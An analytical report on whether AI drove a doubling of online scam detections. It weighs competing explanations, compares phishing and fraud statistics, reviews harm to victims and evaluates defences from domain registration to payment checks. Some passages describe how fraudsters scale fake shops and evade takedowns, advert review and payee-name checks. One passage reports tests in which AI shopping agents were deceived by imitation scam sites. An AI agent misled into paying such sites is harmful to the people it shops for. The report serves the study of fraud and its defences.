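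The number of scams attributed to AI also depends on whether one counts domains or designs. Suppose a developer uses AI once to design a fake shop and sells the design in a kit, and customers put it on 1,000 domains. Counting domains gives 1,000 shops made by AI, while counting designs gives only one, since the other 999 are copies that any kit could have produced ten years ago. Both counts are correct, and a company that wants to emphasise AI can choose the larger.

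Observing how criminals work gives much better evidence that they are using AI agents than examining what they produce. Fagerland could read the hacker's instructions and watch the agents carry them out, so there was no need to infer that agents were involved. An AI company may be able to do the same for criminals who use a model on its servers, by examining the account's activity. It will still miss criminals whose requests look innocent, such as a request for a product page for half-price running shoes, which a real shoe shop could also make.

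Anyone can download and run an open-weight model. Ji told Forlini that attackers can use open models that are about as capable as closed ones and cheaper, though potentially harder to set up. If a criminal runs one on a private machine, no AI company has a record of the conversation. Cases drawn from AI companies' logs will therefore tend to understate the use of open models, and more so if criminals switch to them to avoid being caught.

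A website can observe an agent while it is working, but most bot traffic is not evidence of crime. *AI Drives Surge in Bot and API Threats* (Muncaster, 2026) reports Akamai's finding that AI helped to drive a 300% rise in bot traffic in 2025, to four times its earlier level. This traffic includes bots that collect pages for search engines, compare prices and gather text to train AI models, as well as agents that now shop and book travel for ordinary customers.

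A shopping agent also looks suspicious by older standards, because it may log in from a data centre, fill in a form in two seconds and go straight to the checkout, as a program testing stolen cards would. To find the criminals, a retailer would need to know which agent visits led to a disputed payment or a complaint from the account's owner, and compare the rate with that for human visits. A large rise in agent traffic with no rise in disputes would suggest that people were using agents for convenience rather than fraud.

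### What else could explain the growth

Phishing kits are the strongest alternative to AI as an explanation, partly because investigators can count them. Barracuda, an email security company, found that the number of known kits for rent doubled in 2025, according to BetaNews' *Phishing-as-a-service kits doubled in 2025 as tactics evolve*. Techniques for getting past multi-factor authentication, the extra login check that many services require, appeared in 48% of attacks. Barracuda sells protection against those attacks, but kits have recognisable code, so counting them involves less guesswork than estimating AI use.

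A phishing kit can produce many sites without much help. Talampas (2026), in *One Phishing Kit, 29 Fake Banks*, traces 29 fake online banking sites to a single reusable kit. The criminals used disposable domains, most of which had little or no rating from security services when the sites first appeared. Akamai partly attributes this kind of quick site replacement to AI, but a stock of cheap domains is enough to achieve it.

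Interisle found that criminals acquired 37% of all phishing domains through bulk registration, a service that lets a customer register many names at once. That is about 560,000 of the year's just over 1.5 million phishing domains. A short script can generate the names. An LLM might invent more plausible ones, but the registrar's bulk service is what makes it easy to get so many domains.

Tolerant hosts also help. Cybercrime Information Center's *Phishing Activity in Hosting Networks (ASNs)* lists 8,295 phishing attacks between February and April 2026 at Omegatech, the new Seychelles host in Netcraft's data, on a network with only 5,120 internet addresses. One of Amazon's networks had 6,237 attacks across almost 20 million addresses. A single company that ignores complaints can therefore support more phishing than a much larger network, and it can grow from nothing within months, about as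 fast as any improvement in AI.

People in the industry tend to cite several causes together. In Business Journal Daily's *5 trends poised to redefine cybersecurity in 2026*, Robert Duncan, Netcraft's vice president of product strategy, predicted that Chinese phishing-as-a-service would keep growing, video deepfakes would become more convincing, and AI would improve "the quality and scale of existing fraud". This was a forecast, but he sensibly described AI as something that makes existing operations more productive.

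Forced labour, rather than AI, could explain growth in scams that depend on conversation. Trafficked workers can do the same chatting as an LLM, so a gang that opens another compound can run more investment scams without AI. Forced labour is a weaker explanation for fake shops, where the buyer may never talk to anyone.

Adverts may matter more for fake shops. A fake shop earns nothing without visitors, so cheaper adverts or weaker checks by the platforms could cause a boom on their own by making each shop more profitable. AI could also play a part by producing dozens of versions of an advert until one gets past the checks. Big events are a simpler explanation, since the World Cup gave criminals a reason to build ticket sites in the spring of 2026 that they didn't have the previous summer.

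### Telling the explanations apart

These causes would leave different patterns in Bolster's data. Akamai's published figures and examples touch on some of them.

| Explanation | What would support it | What Akamai has published |
|---|---|---|
| AI-built pages and lures | Many more distinct designs and languages from the same criminals | A statement that attackers do this |
| Kits | Most new sites share code with a few families | 1,200 .shop domains with the same payment page |
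| Forced labour | Growth mainly in scams with long conversations, and falls after raids on compounds | One scam total that combines investment scams with fake shops |
| Cheap or poorly checked adverts | A growing share of victims who arrive through adverts | A counterfeit app store that used a paid social media advert |
| Big events | Event-themed sites that appear beforehand and vanish afterwards | Several fake ticketing and hospitality portals |

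The .shop campaign fits poorly with the view that AI is behind most of the growth. Akamai says criminals use AI to vary their templates, yet these criminals reused a single design. AI may have written the original code, but the criminals produced so many shops by copying it, which was already free before LLMs existed.

Bolster could test this more widely by sorting its detections into families of similar code and counting the families in each quarter. Suppose the 3.2 million scam detections in July to September 2025 fell into 10,000 families. If the 6.4 million in April to June 2026 fell into 11,000, criminals were mainly making more copies. If they fell into 40,000, criminals were producing new designs much faster, and AI would be the obvious explanation. Akamai says security teams already use AI for "infrastructure clustering", so this seems feasible.

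The test is flawed because a criminal could have AI rewrite the same shop 1,000 times so it looks like 1,000 families. Investigators would also have to group sites by where the card details and payments go, which is harder to disguise. If many designs all sent their data to one server, that would be good evidence of automated rewriting, and would also show that the number of criminals hadn't grown.

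Even a perfect count of families couldn't separate the effect of AI from that of kits when criminals buy them together. If a subscriber to a service like EvilTokens sends ten times as many lures as before, the kit and the AI may each have been necessary, so dividing the increase between them makes little sense. The service's own records would be more useful. If customers could switch the AI features on and off, an investigator with the customer database could compare how many accounts were stolen by customers who used those features and by customers who didn't.

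Investigators sometimes obtain evidence from a criminal's own computer. Pogorelec (2026), in *Phishing operator targeting US banks exposed by malware on his own computers*, reports that the threat intelligence company KELA found 818 phishing domains aimed at more than 170 American banks and credit unions, and linked one campaign server to an operator whose computers were infected with malware. The domains alone would look much the same whether a person, a phishing kit or an agent created them, but the files and browser history on the operator's computers could show which.

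## Whether other counts of scams, phishing and losses agree

Akamai found that scam detections doubled in nine months and overtook phishing. Other organisations count phishing sites, blocked messages, complaints to the authorities and people who lost money. None of the counts below covers scam pages over the same months, so each is a check on only part of Akamai's result.

### Phishing sites

The Anti-Phishing Working Group (APWG) recorded 3.8 million phishing sites in 2025, barely more than the 3.76 million in 2024, according to its *Phishing Activity Trends Report, 4th Quarter 2025* (2026). The quarterly totals fell during 2025, then recovered.

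| Quarter | Phishing sites reported to APWG |
|---|---|
| April–June 2025 | 1,130,393 |
| July–September 2025 | 892,494 |
| October–December 2025 | 853,244 |
| January–March 2026 | 971,181 |
| April–June 2026 | 1,069,681 |

Between the two quarters that Akamai compares, APWG's count rose by 20%, about a third of Bolster's 61% increase in phishing.

Both figures could be right, because APWG counts sites while Bolster probably counts pages. An increase of about a third in the average number of pages per phishing site over the period would be enough to explain the difference (1.61 / 1.20 = 1.34). Bolster's scanner may also find sites that nobody reports to APWG. In APWG's *Phishing Activity Trends Report, 1st Quarter 2026* (2026), the security company Crane Authentication describes a growing number of cloaked sites that check whether a visitor arrived from a particular source, such as a search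 engine or a comment under a video.

The 2026 recovery depends heavily on June. APWG recorded between 318,000 and 330,000 phishing sites each month from January to May, then 425,808 in June. If June had matched April and May, the second-quarter total would have been slightly lower than the first-quarter total and only about 8% higher than the total for July to September 2025.

Part of June's jump may also come from more reports reaching APWG. The number of separate phishing email campaigns in its data more than doubled between May and June, from 20,129 to 45,156. APWG says mail systems sometimes treat the phishing emails people forward to it as harmful and block them.

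The measured change also depends on the starting quarter. APWG's latest total is 5% lower than its total for April to June 2025. If Bolster's phishing count also dipped in the summer of 2025, some of its 61% rise is a rebound.

A separate count, Cybercrime Information Center's *Phishing Activity* (2026), shows much faster growth. Phishing attacks rose 41%, from 1,028,332 between February and April 2026 to 1,450,117 between May and July. The number of targeted brands hardly changed, so criminals were mostly setting up more sites to target the same companies.

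For February to April, APWG's monthly figures add up to 976,851, 5% below the Center's total. APWG counted about 744,000 sites in May and June, so it would have had to count roughly 700,000 in July to match the Center's total for May to July. That is well above even the 597,789 of April 2023. Either phishing surged in July, after Akamai's period had ended, or the Center's sources picked up many sites that APWG missed.

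Crane's own data, by contrast, show slight decreases in web phishing in the last quarter of 2025 and the first quarter of 2026, while phishing by text message and phone call kept growing. So the other counts mostly agree with Akamai that phishing grew, but not on how fast it grew.

### Why the ranking depends on where a company looks

Scams far outnumbered phishing on social media before they overtook phishing in Bolster's data. ZeroFox, a security company that contributes to APWG's reports, classed 52% of the social media threats it confirmed in 2025 as scams. According to APWG, phishing was part of an "other" category that made up about 1%. From April to June 2026, scams made up 22.7% and phishing 3.5%.

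ZeroFox's categories don't match Akamai's. Its scam category includes content that tricks people into giving up personal information, which Akamai might call phishing, and it counts impersonation separately. The drop in scams' share doesn't show that there were fewer scams, because piracy rose from 2% to 19.8% of the threats in a single quarter, which lowered the share of everything else. The jump in piracy looks more like a change in what ZeroFox was monitoring than a change in crime, though APWG gives no reason for it.

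Phishing is still the largest category of harmful content in messaging. ISE Magazine's *AI-Powered Fraud Surges 77% as Enterprises Accelerate Cybersecurity Defenses* reports that phishing made up 49% of the harmful content blocked by Infobip, which carries text messages and other communications for businesses, and that it had grown by 94% in a year. The 61% growth that Bolster saw over three quarters would come to about 89% over a year at a steady pace, so the two companies saw phishing grow at similar rates.

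Phishing's share fell in Bolster's data but may have risen in Infobip's. Infobip's detections of all fraud rose by 77%, and if that figure covers the same blocked content, phishing's share rose from about 45% to 49%.

Infobip's and Bolster's findings are compatible, because Infobip counts messages and Bolster counts what is on the web. Suppose criminals send 10,000 texts for each of 100 fake bank pages, and another group attracts customers to 150 fake shops only through adverts. A web monitor would count 150 scams and 100 phishing pages, while a messaging company would count a million phishing messages and no scams.

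Email resembles text messaging in this respect. Microsoft's *Email threat landscape Q2 2026 trends and insights* (2026) reports that stealing login details was the main aim of malicious links and attachments in April to June 2026, the quarter when Bolster's count of scams reached 6.4 million. But some email scams need no link, such as business email compromise, in which a criminal poses as a colleague or supplier and asks an employee to send money. Microsoft describes one such campaign that reached more than 67,000 people at 42,000 organisations in under three hours. A web monitor would have missed this campaign if the emails contained no link.

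### Complaints and money lost

The FBI's complaint and loss figures give very different rankings. The 2025 complaint numbers come from Help Net Security's *Cybercrime losses break the $20 billion mark* (2026), and the losses from CU Times' *New FBI Report Shows Internet Crimes Continued to Soar in 2025* (2026).

| Rank | By complaints | By money lost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Phishing and spoofing (191,561) | Investment fraud ($8.6 billion) |
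| 2 | Extortion (89,129) | Business email compromise (over $3 billion) |
| 3 | Investment fraud (72,984) | Tech support fraud ($2.1 billion) |

Investment fraud cost about $118,000 per complaint. A phishing complaint may involve no loss, because people also report emails they didn't fall for. If a thief uses a phished password to empty an account, the victim may report the theft as another kind of fraud.

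Phishing also tops the complaints partly because the FBI divides scams among many categories. HSToday's *Cryptocurrency, AI and Cyber Scams Cost U.S. Almost $21 Billion in 2025* gives a total of about 453,000 complaints for all online fraud. Even if that total includes every phishing complaint, about 261,000 other complaints remain. Subtracting business email compromise and card and cheque fraud, which aren't the consumer scams Akamai describes, leaves about 218,000. Scams as a group therefore probably outnumbered phishing in the FBI's 2025 data, earlier than they did in Bolster's data.

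Complaints to the FBI rose by 17% in 2025 and losses by 26%, to $20.9 billion, so neither doubled. But the year ended before scams overtook phishing in Bolster's data, and if the growth Akamai reports was steady, most of it came after 2025.

Losses rose by 26% while complaints rose by 17%, so the average loss per complaint rose by about 7%. Criminals can take more from each victim, or choose victims with larger savings, without putting up more web pages. Victims aged 60 and over filed about 20% of the complaints in 2025 but suffered about 37% of the losses, according to figures in CyberScoop.

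Detections can also double while losses stay the same, if a gang replaces each fake shop twice as often but attracts the same number of buyers.

Complaints to the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) show a similar pattern in losses. Fortune's *'What a fool I was'* (2026), an Associated Press story, puts reported scam losses at a record $15.9 billion. That appears to be the FTC's total for 2025, which Gallup's *United States of Scams* (2026) rounds to $16 billion. Some victims report to both the FTC and the FBI, so adding the two totals would count some losses twice.

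### The scams that nobody reports

Most victims never contact a federal agency. Gallup surveyed a random sample of 5,173 American adults and estimated that 15.1 million people, or 6% of adults, lost money to a scam in 2025. Their losses came to about $68 billion, more than four times the FTC's total.

Victims told their bank in 55% of cases, but only 13% of scams reached the FTC or federal law enforcement. Among people who reported to nobody, 75% said the victim didn't expect reporting to help recover the money, and 58% said the victim was unsure where to report.

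The size of the loss makes a big difference:

- under $125, victims reported 3% of scams to the FTC or federal law enforcement
- from $125 to $1,999, they reported 11%
- from $2,000 upwards, they reported 20%

This makes official figures a poor test of Akamai's finding, because fake shops usually take a small amount from each victim. Suppose a million people each lose $60 to fake shops and 1,000 people each lose $100,000 to investment scams. The true losses are $60 million and $100 million. At Gallup's reporting rates, the authorities would hear about only $1.8 million of the fake shop losses and $20 million of the investment losses. If the number of fake shop victims then doubled, total losses would rise by 38%, but reported losses would rise by only 8%.

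The official figures can also change because more or fewer people report their losses. A campaign that persuaded more people to contact the FTC would raise its total even if criminals stole no more than before.

Gallup's $68 billion is a rough estimate. About 310 people in the sample had personally lost money, so each represents nearly 49,000 adults. One respondent who lost $100,000 would add about $5 billion to the total, before any adjustment for extreme answers. But Gallup asked only about the most expensive scam in each household, so it missed smaller ones. A coalition of companies, including banks, Meta and the fraud-protection seller Netcraft, paid for the survey. Even so, a random sample is a better guide to the number of victims than complaints are, because it includes people who told nobody.

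Some estimates are far larger. The headline in Fortune mentions more than $500 billion a year, and the security company Bitdefender (2026) calls online scams a trillion-dollar industry. The estimates are too far apart to show whether scams doubled in nine months.

### What people tell surveys

Three surveys roughly agree on how many Americans lose money to scams in a year. Gallup's figure is 6%. The Global Anti-Scam Alliance's *State of Scams in The United States of America* (2026) found that 9% of 3,110 adults had lost money or data. In F-Secure's *US Scam Intelligence & Impacts Report 2026*, 90% of 1,000 respondents had encountered a scam attempt, 15% of those fell victim, and 57% of the victims lost money, which implies that about 8% of all respondents lost money.

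F-Secure's survey is more useful for testing a trend because it also has figures for the previous year. The share of Americans who encountered a scam attempt at least once a month rose only from 68% to 69%. That is weak evidence against a doubling of attempts, because someone who went from two a month to four would give the same answer both times.

Fake invoices, investment scams and banking or payment scams rose from 25% of attempts in 2025 to 58% in 2026, which supports Akamai's view that criminals are going after money more directly. The same three types made up half of all attempts in F-Secure's international survey, according to Help Net Security's *The scam economy has found its AI upgrade*.

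Fake shops are Akamai's everyday example of a scam, but shopping scams fell from 19% of attempts to 6% in the American survey. F-Secure suggests that criminals may be moving away from them, or that better protection is keeping them from reaching shoppers. Either explanation would be hard to reconcile with a boom in fake shops.

A third possibility is that people don't notice fake shops. A badly written invoice is obviously a scam, but a shopper who looks at a fake shop and leaves may never know it was fake. In F-Secure's data, shopping scams accounted for 16% of victims but only 6% of attempts. In Gallup's survey, scams most often began with buying something on a website, at 17%.

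In F-Secure's most dramatic result, the share of victims who lost money more than tripled, from 17% to 57%. The latest figure is based on about 135 victims, which gives a margin of error of about eight percentage points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the rise, but a change in the question might. The 2026 answers add up to about 100%, as they would if each victim could choose only one consequence, such as losing money, time or personal information. If the 2025 survey had a different rule, the two years aren't comparable. The FBI's 26% rise in losses is also no sign of a tripling, though it covers a different period.

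The survey in Consumer Reports' *2026 Consumer Cyber Readiness Report* (2026), published in October, can't be used to test the trend, because Consumer Reports asked whether people had ever encountered a scam or cyberattack. It questioned 4,682 adults in March and April and found that 17% had lost money at some point, including 7% who got it back, and that the median loss was $235. Among the attempts people remembered, a message with a suspicious link was one of the most common, at 77%. As in the FBI's complaints, people see phishing most often, even when other schemes cost them more.

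### The counts side by side

| Source | What it counts | Period | Result | Agrees with Akamai? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| APWG | Reported phishing sites | July–September 2025 to April–June 2026 | Up 20% | Phishing rose, but much more slowly |
| Cybercrime Information Center | Phishing attacks | February–April to May–July 2026 | Up 41% | Phishing rose, partly after Akamai's period |
| ZeroFox, in APWG | Social media threats | 2025 | Scams 52%, phishing about 1% at most | Scams ahead, but earlier |
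| Infobip, in ISE Magazine | Blocked harmful content | One year | Phishing 49%, up 94% | On phishing growth, but not on the ranking |
| Microsoft | Malicious links and attachments in email | April–June 2026 | Login theft the main aim | Not on the ranking |
| FBI, in Help Net Security | Complaints and losses | 2025 against 2024 | Losses up 26%; phishing the largest single complaint category | Scams probably ahead as a group, but no doubling |
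| FTC, in Gallup | Reported losses | 2025 | $16 billion | Can't test either claim |
| Gallup | Adults who lost money | 2025 | 6% | Can't test the trend |
| F-Secure | Scam attempts people noticed | 2025 to 2026 | Exposure flat; more demands for direct payment | On the shift to direct payment, but not on volume |
| Consumer Reports | Adults who ever lost money | Spring 2026 | 17% | Can't test the trend |

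None of these sources confirms that scams doubled. F-Secure's flat exposure figure comes closest to contradicting it, but it is weak evidence. An independent count of fake shops and other scam pages, using the same definition every quarter, would be a much better test.

In 2025, scams probably outnumbered phishing in FBI complaints and clearly did so on social media, but phishing still leads in email and business messaging. The claim that scams overtook phishing "for the first time" is therefore true only of Bolster's data.

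### Harm to victims

The day before Akamai's report, the Identity Theft Resource Center (ITRC), the non-profit whose survey found so many victims paying for help to recover their money, published figures on how scams affect people. Over 80% of one group in a survey reported suicidal thoughts, though Muncaster writes as if the figure covers all scam victims in the US.

Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Shame and sleepless nights haunt scam victims* that in August and September 2026 the ITRC surveyed 1,111 American adults and, separately, 197 victims who had contacted it for help during the previous year. The 80% must come from the scam victims among the 1,111. According to the ITRC, 90.9% of those with suicidal thoughts had paid someone who promised to fix the damage, compared with 6.5% of the scam victims who had contacted it.

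Neither Pogorelec nor Muncaster says how many of the 1,111 were scam victims. There were about 67 if the rate was close to Gallup's 6% for one year, or about 270 if the question covered a lifetime and the rate matched Gallup's 24%.

Even with the larger number, the group would not be typical. In Gallup's random sample, 73% of people in affected households said the scam had harmed their mental health or wellbeing, but only 28% called the effect very negative. People with suicidal thoughts would presumably choose that answer. Gallup's figure includes victims' relatives, so the share among victims themselves may be somewhat higher, but it seems unlikely to reach 80%. GASA found that 59% of victims reported at least some effect on their mental wellbeing.

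The ITRC's results also vary widely between groups and years. In its 2025 survey, a quarter of general consumers had seriously considered self-harm after an identity crime, up 20 percentage points from the year before, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *A Quarter of Scam Victims Have Considered Self-Harm*. The share was 68% among people who identified themselves as victims and 14% among those who had contacted the ITRC. The questions may differ between editions, but differences this large suggest that the result depends heavily on who answers.

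The lower rate among people who contacted the ITRC could mean that its support helps. It could also mean that people in the deepest distress are less likely to seek help or to answer a survey afterwards. For its *2025 Consumer Impact Report* (2025), the ITRC emailed a sample of the victims it had assisted, and only 4% completed the questionnaire.

The 80% figure therefore can't represent all victims, but even a much lower rate could be very serious. If 1% of the people in Gallup's estimate had suicidal thoughts, that would be about 150,000 Americans in one year.

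Shame is common too, and may be one reason so many scams go unreported. Among scam victims who contacted the ITRC, 54.8% felt ashamed or embarrassed. In the general group, 67.2% said organisations they had asked for help made them feel the scam was their own fault.

Stolen information often does its damage slowly, and totals of money lost leave out the time victims spend dealing with it, so they are an incomplete basis for comparing scams with phishing. Pogorelec reports that 64% of the identity theft victims who contacted the ITRC had spent more than 40 hours trying to fix the problem, and most had still not resolved it. Some had discovered the theft more than a year after it happened.

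Small losses can also cause hardship. The median loss in Gallup's survey was $500, yet 46% of affected households called the scam a moderate or severe financial hardship. Among those earning less than $80,000 a year, 58% did. One woman in her sixties, who relies on food pantries, told Gallup that the $100 she lost to a fake job offer could have paid for a month's petrol.

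## Which defences act on which step

A fake shop needs a domain name, a server, visitors and a way to take payment, and it usually gets each from a different company. Any of those companies could stop the scam. But a registrar or an advertising platform earns money from the criminal and loses little when a shopper pays for goods that never arrive.

### Registering the domain

A registrar can check that a buyer's email address and phone number work, restrict who may register, or refuse names that contain a famous brand. Nosyk, Korczyński and colleagues (2025), in *INFERMAL*, compared registrars' practices with the number of phishing domains that criminals bought from them in 2023 and early 2024. With other differences held constant:

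- checks on contact details went with 70% fewer malicious domains
- restrictions on who could register went with 63% fewer
- each dollar of discount went with 49% more
- tools for registering domains or opening accounts automatically went with about five times as many

The study's abstract applies the 49% figure to any cut in the fee, but in the results, a dollar off the ordinary price is associated with only about 7% more malicious domains. These figures are also correlations, and some are odd. For example, registrars that offered free security certificates had 81% fewer malicious domains, although a free certificate should help a phisher.

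Criminals can also move to other domain endings. Nosyk and colleagues cite earlier research which found that spammers did this after China's .cn registry tightened its rules and raised its minimum price from about 15 cents to $10. Phishers returned to .cn years later. In *Registration, Detection, and Deregistration*, Lim, Mok and colleagues (2025) found more phishing there after the company Freenom stopped giving domains away.

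Still, a few registrars could make a large difference. In *A Longitudinal Study of Recently Observed Malicious Domains* (2026), ten registrars handled 59.2% of the attack domains with a known registrar. If contact checks cut malicious registrations at those ten by 70%, the total would fall by 41%, as long as none of the deterred buyers switched to another registrar. If half of them switched to one of the other 4,464 registrars, the total would fall by about 21%.

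When Nosyk and colleagues tested registrars, only six of 31 checked that a phone number worked, and two blocked names containing well-known brands. Another registrar automatically recommended a name containing "facebook-login-page" as suitable for an official Facebook login page.

Brand filters would miss many scams. In *ReDence*, Kaur, Horáček and colleagues (2026) tested a program that judges a site by its web address alone. It caught 19% of 1,551 scam sites.

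### Taking pages down

Once a scam is online, someone has to find it, collect evidence and persuade a registrar or host to act. In October 2026, Kaur and colleagues at Louisiana State University measured how well this worked. Their AI system, ReDence, investigated 552,809 websites that had recently obtained security certificates. It flagged 4,054, and the researchers confirmed 4,042 of them as scams. They reported every scam site immediately and kept checking for seven days.

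| Type of scam | Offline at first check | Offline within seven days | Median time to go offline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank or card company impersonation | 46.0% | 80.5% | 40 hours |
| Tech support | 32.9% | 67.1% | 54 hours |
| Investment | 16.5% | 37.6% | 103 hours |
| Online purchase | 11.3% | 30.9% | 138 hours |

The medians appear to cover only sites that went offline after the first check. About seven in ten of the online purchase scams, which include fake shops, were still online a week after the researchers reported them.

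Across all categories, 34.8% of sites that tried to steal login details were offline at the first check, compared with 12.6% of the others. That gap may help explain why scams grew faster than phishing in Akamai's data. Criminals have a good reason to build fake shops if those survive for weeks while a copied bank page disappears in two days.

The researchers had no comparison group of unreported scam sites, so the table doesn't show how much the reports helped. Some sites may have gone offline because their owners closed them. Of the 71 companies that received reports, 27 never replied, and 26 confirmed that the reports had contributed to 583 takedowns.

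Nosyk and colleagues compared phishing domains they reported with ones they didn't, and reporting made no visible difference. The 768 reported domains lasted an average of 70 minutes, and the unreported ones lasted 61. Registrars may already have known about both groups from the lists of phishing sites they subscribe to.

An hour is far shorter than other estimates, partly because that study included only domains that registrars or registries disabled within a month. Lim and colleagues found that phishing domains stayed registered for an average of 11.5 days after detection, or 23 days if they imitated a brand's name. *An Overview of 7726 User Reports* (2025), a study of suspicious texts that British phone users forwarded to their networks, found a median domain lifetime of 118 days. A domain can stay registered after its scam page has gone, and scammers sometimes register an old name again.

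### Why single takedowns fail

Akamai writes in a product brief for Brand Guardian that several replacements are already live by the time a defender removes one site. Akamai has a commercial interest in this claim because it sells a faster service, but arithmetic supports the general point.

Suppose a criminal needs six hours to replace a fake shop. If each shop survives for 138 hours, the criminal has a shop online 96% of the time (138 ÷ 144). Cutting the survival time to 40 hours reduces that only to 87%. The survival time would have to fall to six hours to reduce it to 50%, and even that won't help much if the criminal already has a spare shop running.

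The calculation is a little too pessimistic, because a new shop has to attract visitors again. The old shop's adverts may point to a dead address, and the new one does not appear in search results. Each replacement also needs a new domain name, but a single $60 sale more than covers the $10 cost.

### Removing a whole campaign

Defenders do better if they find what scam sites have in common. They start with one confirmed scam page and look for details that few legitimate sites would share, such as an unusual line of code, a contact address or the destination of the payment form. They search for other sites with the same details, check the matches, and report the whole group to the registrars, hosts and payment companies involved.

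*A Case Study of a Phishing Cluster Targeting German Universities* (2026) linked fake university login pages through details they shared. The pages contained the same hidden form field, and many sent passwords to a script with the same unusual name. Web searches for those details returned only a limited set of sites, all with academic themes.

Contact details can connect sites that use different hosts. In a counterfeit-shopping case from *The Anatomy of Scam Scenarios* (2026), one email address linked a domain on Alibaba's cloud service to shops on Shopify. Someone who looked only at server addresses would have seen two unrelated groups.

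Page design is useful but less reliable. *Anansi* (2026), a study of job scams, found the same homepage template on 42 of 218 websites. That could mean one gang with 42 sites, or 42 customers of the same kit seller. The German university study has the same problem, since several criminals could be privately sharing the phishing kit it describes.

A shared payment account or collection server is better evidence, and removing it does more damage. If 1,200 shops send card details to one server, shutting it down stops all of them from collecting cards until the criminals change the code. But registrars and hosts need to act at about the same time, before the criminals can move the domains.

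Scammers can also adapt by giving each fake shop its own server, design and payment account. That makes the shops harder to group, but the scammers lose much of the saving from sharing.

Bolster's *2026 fraud trends report* argues for detecting this infrastructure before a scam goes live. That would deal with dormant domains, but a registrar can hardly suspend an empty site for fraud without other evidence. A look-alike name alone probably isn't enough, though a link to a known criminal payment account might be.

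### Does AI make investigations faster?

Akamai, as quoted by Muncaster, says security teams use AI to cut investigations "from days to less than an hour". It attributes the speedup to automated analysis, infrastructure grouping and evidence collection.

The experiments by Kaur and colleagues make the "less than an hour" part believable. ReDence took a median of 44 seconds to investigate a site and was right about 96% of the time. Two experienced people, with up to two minutes for each site, identified 37 of 60 scams, were unsure about 13 and judged the other ten legitimate. They might have done much better with an hour per site, so the test doesn't show that investigations used to take days. It also covers only single sites, whereas Akamai's claim seems to include mapping a whole campaign.

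Investigation is only part of the delay. Suppose an investigator needs two days to build a case and the registrar takes another five to act. Cutting the investigation to an hour reduces the total from seven days to just over five. In the October test, investigating a fake shop took 44 seconds, and the shops that went offline typically did so more than five days later.

Better evidence could also reduce the time registrars take. Twelve companies gave feedback on ReDence's reports, which list each observation and how the system made it. They said the reports included suspicious details their own analysts had missed and made complaints easier to check. These benefits seem more valuable than the time saved on investigation, because registrars and hosts are slowest to deal with the scams that look most like ordinary businesses.

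### Adverts and social platforms

The counterfeit shops linked by one email address found buyers through adverts on Facebook and Instagram that impersonated clothing brands. A platform can stop such adverts by verifying advertisers' identities, checking where the adverts lead and acting on complaints. Scammers respond by hijacking established advertisers' accounts or showing the platform's reviewers a harmless page.

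Platforms have a financial reason to be lenient with scam advertisers. *Meta is earning a fortune on a deluge of fraudulent ads, documents show*, published by Reuters in November 2025, cites internal documents in which Meta projected that about 10% of its 2024 revenue, or $16 billion, would come from adverts for scams and banned goods. Meta banned advertisers only when its systems were at least 95% certain of fraud, and charged higher rates to suspected scammers below that threshold.

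A threshold that high protects honest advertisers but leaves users exposed to many scams. If a platform is 90% sure that each of 1,000 advertisers is a scammer, and its estimates are accurate, keeping them all spares about 100 honest businesses and lets about 900 scammers continue. The higher rates may discourage some scammers, but they also bring Meta more money from those who stay.

Fines may be too small to change this. Reuters reported that, according to one Meta document, the company earned $3.5 billion every six months from the scam adverts with the highest legal risk, while it expected penalties of up to $1 billion.

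Meta replied that the documents gave a selective view and that the 10% estimate was "rough and overly-inclusive" because it counted many legitimate adverts. It also said that user reports of scam adverts had fallen by 58% in 18 months. That would be progress if users remained equally likely to report scams, but people who get no response may stop reporting. Meta hasn't given a replacement figure that would let outsiders judge how far off the 10% estimate was.

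Two US senators asked federal regulators to investigate Meta after the article appeared, and the US Virgin Islands sued the company in December 2025. European negotiators went further and agreed to make platforms pay for some fraud.

### The victim's decision

Browsers and security extensions warn people about known scam sites. When Kaur and colleagues first checked their 4,042 sites, at least one of four popular tools warned about 61.2% of those that stole login details, but only 17.4% of the others. Google Safe Browsing, which protects Chrome, Safari and Firefox, covered 16.3% of all sites at the first check and 33.0% a week later.

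The lack of a warning is therefore very weak evidence that a shop is honest. Warnings also tend to come late. Lim and colleagues cite earlier research in which 75% of phishing victims reached a site before the warning lists included it.

Some people now ask a chatbot about a suspicious message. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that people used ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times as often as others used it to carry them out. OpenAI benefits from that comparison, and it can't recognise every scammer among its users. But asking a chatbot makes sense, since it is available when someone is deciding whether to pay.

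How well an AI detects scams depends on what it can examine. A fake giveaway in the ReDence study offered a branded backpack to people who completed a short survey. The AI let the countdown run out and saw it restart, then found that the names of the supposed previous winners led nowhere. It completed the survey, was told it had won a backpack and reached a page that asked for a credit card number. A chatbot that sees only a pasted text message can't make these checks.

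In a laboratory test, ReDence missed 31 of 1,551 scams and wrongly flagged 47 of 1,500 legitimate sites, about 3%. In October it wrongly flagged only 12 of more than half a million sites, probably because most new websites look nothing like a scam. The laboratory false-alarm rate is a better guide for a worried shopper, who will mostly ask about sites that look doubtful. The researchers were also testing their own system.

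AI agents that shop for people can fall for scams. *ScamWorld* (2026) tested six models, several of them small and cheap, on imitation scam websites. Sites offering goods that the seller couldn't or wouldn't deliver deceived them 24% to 47% of the time, and sites that diverted the payment to a personal account deceived them 10% to 39% of the time. A person who asks an agent to find cheap running shoes may get less protection than one who asks it whether a particular shop is genuine.

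### The payment

A bank can compare the name the customer enters with the name on the receiving account. If a payment meant for a shoe company is going to a private individual, the bank warns the customer before they send it. British banks introduced these checks in 2020, and banks in the euro area have had to offer them since October 2025.

The check works best when the scammer claims to be someone the victim can name. It doesn't help if the victim believes the false name on the account. A scammer can also open an account for a company whose name resembles the shop's. Scammers may also tell victims to ignore the warning, or ask for cryptocurrency instead.

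Since October 2024, British banks have been able to hold a suspicious transfer for up to 72 hours longer than before while they investigate. The delay gives the victim time to talk to someone, which many scams depend on preventing.

It is difficult to choose which payments to hold. Suppose one payment in 10,000 goes to a scammer, and a bank's software stops 80% of those payments and 1% of honest ones. Out of a million payments, it would stop 80 scams and about 10,000 honest payments, or about 125 honest payments for every scam it caught. The bank can ask for a quick confirmation in most of those cases, but a scammer who has won the victim's trust can coach the victim through it.

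Card payments go through different checks. A shop needs an acquirer, the company that processes its card payments, and acquirers are supposed to vet the business first. *Distance from the Truth* (2026) describes how this vetting can fail. A criminal might present a real company's registration without any right to act for it, or get one business approved and then run another's sales through the account. These are illustrations, so they don't show how often vetting fails.

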